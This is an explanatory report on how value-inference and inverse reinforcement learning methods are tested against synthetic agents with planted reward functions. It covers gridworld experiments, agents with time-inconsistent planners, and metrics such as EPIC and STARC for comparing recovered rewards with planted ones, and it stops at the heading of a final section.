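# Testing value inference on synthetic agents whose values are known

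## What do value inference and idealization mean, and what is a planted value?

Value inference is the task of working out what an agent values now from its behaviour, choices or statements. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Idealization is the task of working out what the same agent would want if it were better informed or reflected longer. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for value inference over several decades. Most work on idealization was by philosophers until some writers on artificial intelligence took it up to work out what a machine far more capable than its makers should aim for.

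Researchers have a standard way to test whether a value inference method gives correct answers. They build a synthetic agent, write its values themselves, hide those values from the method and see whether the method finds them. A *planted value* is an objective that a designer writes into a synthetic agent for this purpose. It is the *ground truth*, the known correct answer against which researchers check the method's output.

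### Rewards, policies and planners

When a woman drives home from work, her *state* at any moment is the junction she is at, the time and the amount of traffic. Her *actions* are the turns she can take. A *reward function* expresses what she cares about in numbers, scoring each state or action by how good it is for her. A minute in a traffic jam might score −1 and a stretch of road along the river +2. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does in every state, such as turning left at the church before five o'clock and driving straight on after five.

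Something has to turn the scores into the turns, and researchers call that procedure the *planner*. A perfect planner finds the policy with the highest expected total of

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The whole arrangement of states, actions, rewards and the chances that an action leads from one state to another is a *Markov decision process*.

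Real drivers sometimes take the worse turn. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe as the field's standard model. Such an agent chooses better actions more often, with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. Suppose that turning left is worth 2 to the driver and turning right is worth 1. With β = 1 she turns left on about 73 evenings in 100, and with β = 5 on more than 99. With β = 0 she might as well toss a coin.

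Boltzmann errors are random, whereas people often err in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed the student planned well would have to conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. More plausibly, the student had an ordinary reward function, which favoured finishing on time, but a flawed planner, which misjudged how long the work would take. The observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together.

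### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It works less well when nobody knows what numbers to assign. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older example of this, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. *Inverse* reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

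This form of the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one use Russell had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, because such models are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then derived three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what an observer of people would have. Ng and Russell give two purposes for the work, which are to acquire a skill from someone who already has it and to find out which reward function a natural system is optimizing. This report uses "value inference" to mean the second.

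Rawat and Rust trace the idea to two earlier lines of work, Rudolf Kalman's in control theory in 1964 and that of economists who estimated preferences from choices in the 1970s and 1980s. The economists' work shows why a reward function is useful even when there is already a record of the behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data are little help in predicting what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then calculated how they would behave under others.

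Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant that had learned to imitate a demonstrator then failed completely, while one trained on an inferred reward function learned a new way to crawl. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

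Interest in AI safety came from a related idea. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a machine meant to help people must act on a human reward function that it does not know at the start.

Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward function scores everything zero, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy stand out as far as possible from the alternatives. Later methods use other rules, but the ambiguity remains, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed.

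### Why researchers plant values

Suppose a method infers that the driver would accept two extra minutes on the road for one minute of river view. We can't look up whether this is correct. We could ask her, but her reply would be more behaviour to interpret, and she may never have thought about the trade-off.

A researcher can test whether the inferred reward function predicts the driver's next trips. Brian Ziebart and colleagues did something like this in 2008 with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their method predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back. Accurate prediction does not establish that the inferred values are the driver's own. Rawat and Rust show how to construct a reward function that predicts well but is generally wrong. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. If the agent chooses in roughly the Boltzmann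 manner, this reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly. But suppose the driver turns left at the church only because the river road lies beyond it. The function assigns the river's value to the turn itself, so it predicts that she will keep turning left even if the river road is closed.

This is why the field turned to synthetic agents. Giles and Chan say they have no access to the true reward of any particular human, so they begin with simulated *demonstrators*, the agents whose behaviour the method observes. Shah and colleagues give the same reason for working in simulation, and add that it produces far more data than they could easily collect from people.

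The smallest agent in Giles and Chan has two actions. The first usually yields an apple and the second usually yields a banana, but with probability ε the outcomes swap. The designer plants a preference for either apples or bananas, and the inference method has to identify which. When ε is one half, the action makes no difference to the outcome, so the behavior of an agent with a fixed policy reveals nothing about its preference, and the best available method can only guess. There is still a right answer, because the designer recorded it before the method ran. Since that answer doesn't depend on the method, a researcher can call the method's output wrong even when the method had no way to do better.

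### What a person would want

Even if a method inferred someone's present values without error, acting on those values might still be a poor way to help them. Philosophers have long discussed the idea that a person's good is what they would want if they were fully informed, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes something similar as the goal for a very powerful AI.

In Yudkowsky's opening example, a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asked for box A. He calls what a person would want after this kind of idealization their *extrapolated volition*, and he sets out four conditions under which to ask what that would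 be.

The first is that the person *knew more*, as in the example of the boxes. The second is that the person *thought faster*. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simpler method.

The third condition concerns what we would want if we *were more the people we wished we were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says he is doing it to protect others, but in truth he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Extrapolating from that hope gives a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

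The last condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. Nobody forms their views alone, so an extrapolation has to include the influence people would have on one another. "Coherent" in the title refers to a further step, in which the AI combines the extrapolated wishes of all humankind and acts where they agree. One can ask about a single person's extrapolated volition without that step.

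Yudkowsky uses *distance* to describe how far an extrapolation takes a person from their present self. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B, because he would agree at once that he wants it if someone explained the facts. The decision to spare Steve is at medium distance, since Fred would need education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the extrapolated wish incomprehensible. *Spread* refers to cases where the extrapolation is unpredictable or could have several results.

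A person's volition can't be read directly, as Yudkowsky remarks, so someone must define a procedure that takes in facts about the person, perhaps including the complete state of their brain, and produces an account of what they would want. Calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not mean that it extrapolates volition. Yudkowsky writes that one could give that name to a process that imagines the person replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Anyone who rejects that process needs grounds for accepting a less ridiculous one.

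### Two tasks, two kinds of answer

Value inference describes what an agent actually values, while idealization describes what it would value under conditions that never occur. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, marks the difference by using "want*" for what the imagined, improved person wants.

The diamond example is close to the border between value inference and idealization. Fred already values the diamond and is mistaken only about where it is. A good inference method that allowed for his mistake would report that he wants the diamond, and the choice of box B would follow from that. His hatred of Steve is harder to place. A faithful report of what Fred values now would include his wish to see Steve dead and his disapproval of such wishes. An account of his extrapolated volition would leave out the wish, and both reports could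 be correct.

Fred's idealized values can also differ from what he will actually want in a few decades, because people change for bad reasons as well as good ones. Arbital makes this objection to asking an AI what civilizations will think in a thousand years, since by then everyone might have accidentally altered their own brains and ended up in a stupor of bliss. Idealization includes only changes that come from learning facts, weighing arguments or understanding oneself, while in any actual history other causes also change what people want.

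A designer can test a value inference method by giving an agent known values and checking whether the method recovers them. A comparable test of idealization would need an agent whose designer knew, independently of the procedure being tested, what the agent would want on reflection. Yudkowsky did not know this even about himself. He was prepared to call the answer he would give under the four conditions the right one, but added that he could not say what it was. The remaining question is whether a designer could know this about a synthetic agent, which would make such a test possible.

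## How is an agent with planted values built and used as a test?

Most designers who plant values in an agent start with a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. A gridworld is far simpler than anything a person deals with, but a computer can work out exactly what a perfect planner with a given reward function would do on every square.

### From a reward to behaviour

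The designer first chooses the environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used a five-by-five grid. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by Shaz-5, a programmer who rebuilt their experiments, the agent starts in the lower-left square and the run ends when it reaches the upper-right one. It can step north, south, east or west, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead.

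The designer next chooses the reward function. Ng and Russell rewarded only one square, according to *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field. On a similar board in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the exit corner is worth 1 and every other square 0. The designer can also randomize part of the layout, as in that paper's second board, which has two coloured objects in random positions. Randomizing makes it less likely that a method does well only because its author had one layout in mind.

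The designer then chooses a planner, and Ng and Russell chose a perfect one.

Once the reward and the planner are set, the designer generates behaviour. The simplest record is the agent's whole policy, which on the small board is 25 arrows, one per square. A more realistic record is a set of walks. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013) uses walks on a ten-by-ten board, where the agent moves as intended with probability 0.65, stays put with probability 0.15 and goes in a random direction with probability 0.2. A program computes the best policy, simulates an agent that follows it and samples the agent's moves.

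Finally, the designer withholds the reward function and gives the method everything else: the map, the possible moves, the chance of slipping and the recorded behaviour. Ng and Russell also assume that the agent plans perfectly, which is true on their board.

### From behaviour back to a reward

The method now has to work backwards. Let a\* be the action that the agent takes on a square, and let R be the list of 25 unknown rewards. Let P(a\*) be the table of probabilities that this action leads from each square to each other square, and P(a) the same table for some other action a. The value V of standing on a square is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

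V = R + γP(a\*)V, and therefore V = (I − γP(a\*))⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. If the agent plans perfectly, no other action can lead to squares with a higher expected value. For every other action a, then,

(P(a\*) − P(a))(I − γP(a\*))⁻¹R ≥ 0

On the small board this gives three inequalities for each of 25 squares, or 75 in all. Many reward functions satisfy them, including any that gives every square the same reward.

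To choose among these, Ng and Russell's method measures how much better the agent's action is than the next best one on each square and adds up the gaps. It then subtracts a penalty, equal to λ times the summed size of the rewards, and picks the reward function with the highest result. A cap on the rewards keeps the gaps from growing without limit. The larger λ is, the fewer squares have a nonzero reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) that beyond a certain λ, the best solution is a reward of zero on every square.

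The penalty helps the method on Ng and Russell's board because it favours reward functions with few rewarded squares, and the planted one has only one. The second board in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suits the method under test less well because its planted reward is nonlinear. The method can only represent a reward as a weighted sum of a square's features, such as its distance from a colour, so there may be no weights that reproduce the planted reward exactly.

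When only sample walks are available, the method must work by trial and error. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell's third algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for reward weights under which the observed agent does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list with the first, and looks for new weights under which the observed agent does better than every policy on the list. Ng and Russell tried this on a continuous version of their board, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus some noise. They planted a reward of 1 in one corner region and 0 elsewhere. The programmer Shaz-5 ran the same experiment and described the resulting solutions as reasonable.

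The last step is to compare the recovered reward function with the planted one. Zhu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's first method on a 16-by-16 board. The cosine similarity between the two reward functions was 0.85, where a random guess would score about 0. They also computed the best policy for the recovered reward function, and it matched the agent's policy on 94 per cent of squares.

A designer can also use one agent to compare several methods. *Gridworld navigation*, from the econirl software documentation, does this on an eight-by-eight board by measuring how far each method's estimated choice probabilities are from the true ones. The distances range from 0.0004 for a method that economists developed to 0.6152 for one based on neural networks.

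Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the inferred values depend on the assumed planner. A simulated snake chases a reward around a 48-by-48 board, and each time it collects the reward, a new one appears on a random square. The snake always heads for the current reward, but over the whole run it moves in conflicting directions from the same squares. Ng and Russell's original method looks for one reward function that makes all these moves optimal, and on records of this kind it is likely to return zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore supplied the times at which the reward moved, so that the method could fit a separate reward function to each interval. An observer of real behaviour would have to infer those times first.

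### Planting a flawed planner

The snake pursued each goal efficiently, but people often don't. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that assumes the smoker chooses well, apart from random error, may misjudge what the smoker values. In slides for a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues say they wanted to show that such mistakes arise in simple, everyday situations.

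Their agent chooses by *softmax*, which is another name for the Boltzmann-rational rule, with α in place of β. They use "utility" where Ng and Russell use "reward". The difference lies in how the agent weighs later rewards. It multiplies a utility that will arrive after a delay of d steps by

1/(1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the agent is. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, since tomorrow's money counts for only $55. Move both payments 30 days into the future and the order reverses, because $110 after 31 days counts for about $3.44 and $100 after 30 days for about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. An agent that multiplies by γ for each day of delay never does this, because waiting one more day always costs it the same proportion.

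Evans and colleagues build two kinds of agent that will change their minds, one that doesn't foresee the change and one that does. When the *naive* agent plans, it assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it does now. The *sophisticated* agent knows that its future self will give full weight to whatever is immediately available. In the model, they differ only in the delay they use to predict their choice at the next step, which is d + 1 for the naive agent and 0 for the sophisticated agent. Both use a delay of 0 when they actually make that choice, so only the sophisticated agent predicts it correctly.

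The agent can also hold false beliefs, for instance that a closed noodle shop is open. Evans and colleagues represent its beliefs as probabilities, which the agent updates as it sees more. A complete agent then has five parts:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) stands for the agent's beliefs about the world, U for its utilities, and Y for its type, which records whether it discounts and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. A designer who sets all five parameters has planted a value, U, along with a planner that may pursue it poorly. Evans and colleagues wrote their agents as short programs. Running a program forwards turns θ into behaviour, and an inference procedure can invert the same program to infer probable values of θ from behaviour. A designer can add other systematic errors to such a program in the same way.

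### Alice and the donut shop

The paper's example of the naive planner is Alice, an agent who sets out for a vegetarian cafe and ends up eating donuts. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Suppose a designer plants a utility of 18 for the cafe and 10 for the donut shop, and gives Alice a naive planner with k = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, she makes no random errors and walking costs her nothing. The cafe is five steps away. The donut shop is on the same street, three steps away. At the start she compares

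cafe: 18/(1 + 5) = 3  donuts: 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5

and sets out for the cafe. Three steps later she is beside the shop, with the cafe still two steps ahead, and compares again:

cafe: 18/(1 + 2) = 6  donuts: 10/(1 + 0) = 10

She goes in and eats donuts. Her planted utilities have not changed, so she still values the cafe nearly twice as much as the shop.

The designer then hides the utilities and gives Alice's walk to a method that assumes she plans rationally and without discounting. She walked three steps to a donut shop and ate there, though the cafe was two steps further. Someone who preferred donuts all along would have done the same, so the method infers that Alice values donuts more than the cafe. Her planted utilities rank the cafe higher, but the inferred ranking still fits the walk perfectly and correctly predicts that she will do the same tomorrow.

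A method that correctly models Alice as naive, with k = 1, would not reach that conclusion. Her stop at the shop implies only that a third of the cafe's utility is less than the full utility of the donuts, so the cafe is worth less than 3 times as much as the donuts. The method can't yet determine which she prefers, because the routes to the cafe and the shop are the same for the first three steps.

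Suppose the record also shows where Alice was heading at the start, perhaps because she had asked her phone for directions to the cafe. The method can then use her first comparison too. A sixth of the cafe's utility exceeded a quarter of the donuts' utility, so the cafe is worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the donuts. The inferred range is now 1.5 to 3, which contains the planted ratio of 1.8. The extra information doesn't help the method that assumes rationality recover that ratio. It now has one choice for the cafe and one for donuts, and if it counts them equally, its best estimate is that Alice values the two equally.

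On Evans and colleagues' own map, the information that came from the phone in this example comes from the layout instead. A second, identical donut shop is slightly closer to Alice's starting point, and she would have gone there if she had wanted donuts from the beginning.

If the method isn't given k, it can still express both limits in terms of k. The ratio of the cafe's utility to the donuts' utility must be above (1 + 5k)/(1 + 3k) and below 1 + 2k.

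| k | The cafe is worth more than | and less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times the donuts | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 4 | 1.62 times | 9 times |

The lower limit is above 1 for every positive k, so the method can establish that Alice prefers the cafe however impatient she is, but not how strongly she prefers it. The planted ratio of 1.8 fits every k above 0.4, and a mildly impatient Alice who slightly prefers the cafe would walk the same way as a very impatient one who greatly prefers it. More walks along this street would not distinguish the two, so the designer would have to change the distances.

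A sophisticated agent with the same utilities, whom the paper calls Beth, behaves differently. She foresees that she would give in beside the shop, so she looks for a way around it. If a back street reaches the cafe in six steps, the cafe is worth 18/7, or about 2.57, to her, against 2.5 for donuts, and she takes the back street. If it takes seven steps, the cafe is worth only 2.25 and she goes straight for the donuts. She would expect to resist the donuts while walking past the shop only if she valued the cafe at more than 30. Alice and Beth have the same planted values, but a method that ignores their planners would infer different preferences for them.

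### Inferring the values and the planner together

Real choices include random errors, so these firm limits become probabilities. If α = 1 and each comparison is a single choice between two destinations, Alice sets out for the cafe on about 62 per cent of days and, once beside the shop, stops there about 98 per cent of the time. She does both on roughly 61 per cent of days. An agent that doesn't discount and errs only at random can do both on at most 25 per cent of days, whatever its utilities.

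Evans and colleagues use comparisons of this kind to infer all five parts of the agent at once. Their method tries many combinations of beliefs, utilities, type, k and α. For each one it calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be, and multiplies this by how probable the combination was beforehand:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

The method starts by giving each part a uniform probability within fixed limits. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them.

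Beth's detour is more ambiguous. It could come from a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation or from random error. If the noodle shop is closed, it could also come from someone who wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The method gives each of these three explanations a probability and links them, so that a high utility for noodles helps explain the walk only if the agent believed the shop was open.

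Their last case combines three lunches by the same agent. It eats at the donut shop twice and takes Beth's long way round to the cafe once, yet the model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that it prefers the cafe. The detour is strong evidence because an agent that prefers donuts has little reason to make it, whereas one that prefers the cafe may still give in to donuts on other days. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues gave very noisy choices a lower prior probability. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and can explain the detour only as noise, so its predictions of the agent's next choice are uncertain.

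A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss, and three lunches are too little evidence to support much more. Evans and colleagues report no planted utilities for the lunches, so this isn't a planted-value test and there is no recorded answer to check the 0.59 against. They compared it with the judgements of human volunteers instead.

A designer could turn the case into such a test by planting utilities in thousands of agents, recording three lunches for each, and selecting the agents for which the model puts the probability of preferring the cafe near 0.59. If these probabilities are accurate, about 59 per cent of the selected agents should have a planted preference for the cafe. But if the designer draws the agents from the same starting probabilities and planners that the model assumes, Bayes' theorem guarantees this result for any correctly written program, so the test would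 catch only programming errors. To find out whether the model's assumptions matter, the designer has to build some agents that break them.

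## How is a recovered value compared with the planted one?

A planted-value test ends with two reward functions, the one the designer wrote and the one the method returned. Reward functions with very different numbers can produce exactly the same behaviour, so a method can do as well as any method could and still fail a number-by-number comparison.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

The simplest case is a change of units. A driver who scores a minute in a traffic jam at −10 and a stretch of river at +20, instead of −1 and +2, makes the same turns if she plans perfectly. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the larger scores lead her to make fewer mistakes, but a β ten times as large would have the same effect, so an observer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale.

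*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace each reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state that the agent leaves and s′ the state that it enters. In effect the agent receives an advance when it enters a state with a high potential and repays it on leaving.

Suppose a world has three states, A, B and C. At A and B the agent can "go", which moves it to the next state, or "stay". C is terminal. Moving from B to C gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ(B) be 5 and Φ be 0 elsewhere.

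| Action | Planted reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Stay at C | 0 | 0 |

The shaped column looks like the values of a different agent, one that strongly likes reaching B and strongly dislikes reaching C, yet the best policy is the same. At B, going gives a reward of −4 once, while staying gives −0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. At A, going is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 and staying is worth 0. The agent therefore goes at both, and going beats staying forever by 0.9 at A and 1 at B, as it does under the planted reward.

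Over a whole run the shaping terms cancel, except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and the agent can't affect that term. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other addition to the reward may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. The agent's random errors don't reveal the shaping either, because shaping lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount for every action in a state, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action exactly as often as before.

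### Changing the world

Suppose the method stores the recovered reward in a table indexed by state and action, and someone then swaps the effects of the two actions at A, so that "go" keeps the agent at A and "stay" moves it to B. The table still lists 4.5 for "go" at A. An agent that plans with this table expects 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 from choosing "go" forever and −3.6 from choosing "stay" and then travelling to C, so it never leaves A. An agent with the planted reward would choose "stay", move on to C and collect its reward of 1.

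If the table had listed rewards by the states at both ends of each move, a "go" that ended at A would have had a reward of 0 and the shaping would have stayed harmless. But if "go" always leads from A to B in the observed behavior, a method can't determine whether the agent values the action or the destination. Researchers therefore also test recovered rewards in altered environments.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reports an early experiment of this kind. Its method, AIRL, trains a reward function to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from a learner's, while the learner trains on that reward and becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues generated random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and started each run in state 1. The planted reward was 1 for any action taken in state 0 and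 0 elsewhere. One version of AIRL, which could assign rewards only to states, recovered the planted reward up to a constant. Another version, which could assign rewards to pairs of states and actions, returned a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and used each recovered reward to plan a new policy. The state-only reward led to the best possible policy, while the state-action reward led to one that did little better than moving at random.

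The state-action version had recovered each action's log probability. This is the same kind of reward function that predicted the driver would keep turning left when the river road was closed.

Fu and colleagues also proved that, in environments whose states are suitably connected, a recovered reward that depends only on the state holds under all dynamics if the planted reward also depends only on the state. Their planted reward did, so the restriction suited their test. The three-state world doesn't meet this condition, because its reward is for *moving* to C. A method that can only reward states might return 1/9 for every step spent at C. That makes B worth 1 and A worth 0.9, exactly as before, and the agent behaves identically, so no amount of observation in this world could distinguish the two rewards. If a door is then opened from C back to B, an agent with the planted reward moves back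 and forth between them, collecting 1 each time it arrives at C, while an agent with the recovered reward stays at C.

### Comparing the numbers

*Parameter distance* is the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards. In the three-state world, the shaped list is 6.7 from the planted one. The planted list with its sign reversed, which would make the agent avoid C, is only 2 away. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two reward functions can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or very close together and rank them in opposite orders.

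*Correlation* is less sensitive to the units of reward. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two lists of rewards fit a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only their rankings, so neither changes if the method doubles every reward or adds a constant. Shaping still affects both. Over the five rows of the table above, Pearson's coefficient is −0.74 and Spearman's is −0.73, even though the two reward functions produce the same behaviour.

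### Comparing the consequences

Another approach is to plan with the recovered reward and see how much planted reward the resulting policy loses. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure of this kind that they credit to Choi and Kim, the *inverse learning error*:

ILE = Σ |V(s; π) − V(s; π̂)|

Here π is the best policy for the planted reward and π̂ is the best policy for the recovered one. V(s; π) is the total planted reward that an agent following π can expect from state s, and the sum runs over all states. The shaped table has an error of 0 in the original world and 0.9 once the wires are crossed. Zhu and colleagues counted the squares on which two policies agree, which treats a harmless detour and a disaster alike. The inverse learning error instead weights each mistake by the planted reward it loses.

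The size of the error means little by itself, because the largest possible error differs between environments. On a slippery board of 16 squares, with 50 recorded walks, Snoswell and colleagues report an error of 55 for their algorithm, and of 634 and 597 for two earlier versions they were correcting. The remaining error came from failed walks in the recordings. Even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of runs, and the error fell to zero when they kept only the successful walks.

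The inverse learning error evaluates only the policy that is optimal under the recovered reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how an incorrect reward function can still have zero error. In a version of its example about lunch, someone likes the cafe best, then the noodle shop, then the donut shop, but a method infers the order cafe, donuts, noodles. An assistant with the inferred reward function brings lunch from the cafe every day, so the error is zero until the cafe closes and the assistant brings donuts instead of noodles.

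A correctly recovered value can also fail this test if the computer doesn't find a good policy for it. A computer can find the best policy exactly on a small board, but for a simulated robot it has to search by trial and error. Skalse and colleagues add that such training takes a lot of computation.

A stricter standard is *agreement on the ordering of policies*. Every policy has an expected total reward, so every reward function ranks all policies from best to worst, and two reward functions agree if their rankings are the same. This standard detects the lunch mistake, because the donut and noodle policies have switched places. The rankings agree exactly when the two functions differ only by scaling, by shaping and by changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. But a method working from a few dozen walks will hardly ever get the whole ranking right, and this standard doesn't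 measure how far off it was, which the designer wants to know.

### Reward distances

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", turns agreement on the ordering into a distance. It first removes whatever doesn't affect the ranking. One way is to pick a reference policy π, work out the value V of each state when the agent follows it, and replace each reward with

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

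which is the gain or loss from taking action a once before going back to the reference policy. Dividing the results by their overall size removes the units, and the distance between the two standardised lists is the score.

Suppose the reference policy in the three-state world is never to move. Every state is then worth 0 under the planted reward, so the planted rewards don't change. Under the shaped reward, staying at B is worth −5. The reward for moving from B to C becomes −4 + 5 = 1, and the reward for moving from A to B becomes 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. These are the planted rewards, so the distance is 0.

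*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 for the same ordering to 1 for the opposite one. The paper puts unrelated reward functions near 0.5, although half the distance between two perpendicular lists of length 1 is about 0.71. Nearly all reward functions are unrelated to a given one, so a random guess would score roughly 0.71. With the wires crossed, the shaped table scores 0.70.

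Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero only when the orderings agree, and that a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss in the environment concerned. They also tested 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, where the version of STARC described here had a correlation of 0.86 with the planted reward lost, compared with 0.78 for EPIC, an older distance. In continuous environments, a program can only estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be very inaccurate. In a simulated reaching task, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, although its real distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the candidates correctly.

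A STARC distance holds for only one environment. The shaped table scores a perfect 0 until the wires are crossed, and this problem can't be detected from the score. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used, which is sound advice but requires knowing those probabilities.

EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues, doesn't use transition probabilities at all. It removes shaping with averages over arbitrary moves:

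C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

where X, U and Y are a randomly drawn state, action and next state. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for a particular move out of s and the average reward for moves out of s by the same amount, so the two cancel. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is Pearson's correlation between the two corrected functions over a chosen spread of moves. It is 0 for equivalent functions, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

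If all combinations of state, action and next state count equally, shaped rewards listed by move are at distance 0 from the planted reward. The table listed by action is at distance 0.81, even with the wires untouched, because the average includes cases where "go" leads somewhere unusual. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), the drawback is that the calculation relies on rewards for moves outside the recovered function's training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

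EPIC also depends on which moves the researcher includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, identical to the true one in a simulated maze except that a remote spot pays more than the goal. Measured on an expert's moves, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005. On a mixture of expert and random moves it was 0.40. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. Their theorem does limit the loss, even in environments with new dynamics, to

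16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where ‖R‖ is the size of the planted reward function and K grows when the chosen moves neglect ones that the best policies make. With γ = 0.9 the distance is multiplied by 160 before K and ‖R‖ come in, so the guarantee is worth little unless the distance is tiny.

In the same maze, Gleave and colleagues tried both versions of AIRL. The learners trained alongside the recovered rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent with the true reward, so their behaviour alone would have suggested that AIRL had recovered it. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The EPIC distances, measured on random moves, were 0.57 for the state-only version and 0.78 for the state-action version, the latter worse than for an unrelated reward function.

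### Scoring in 2026

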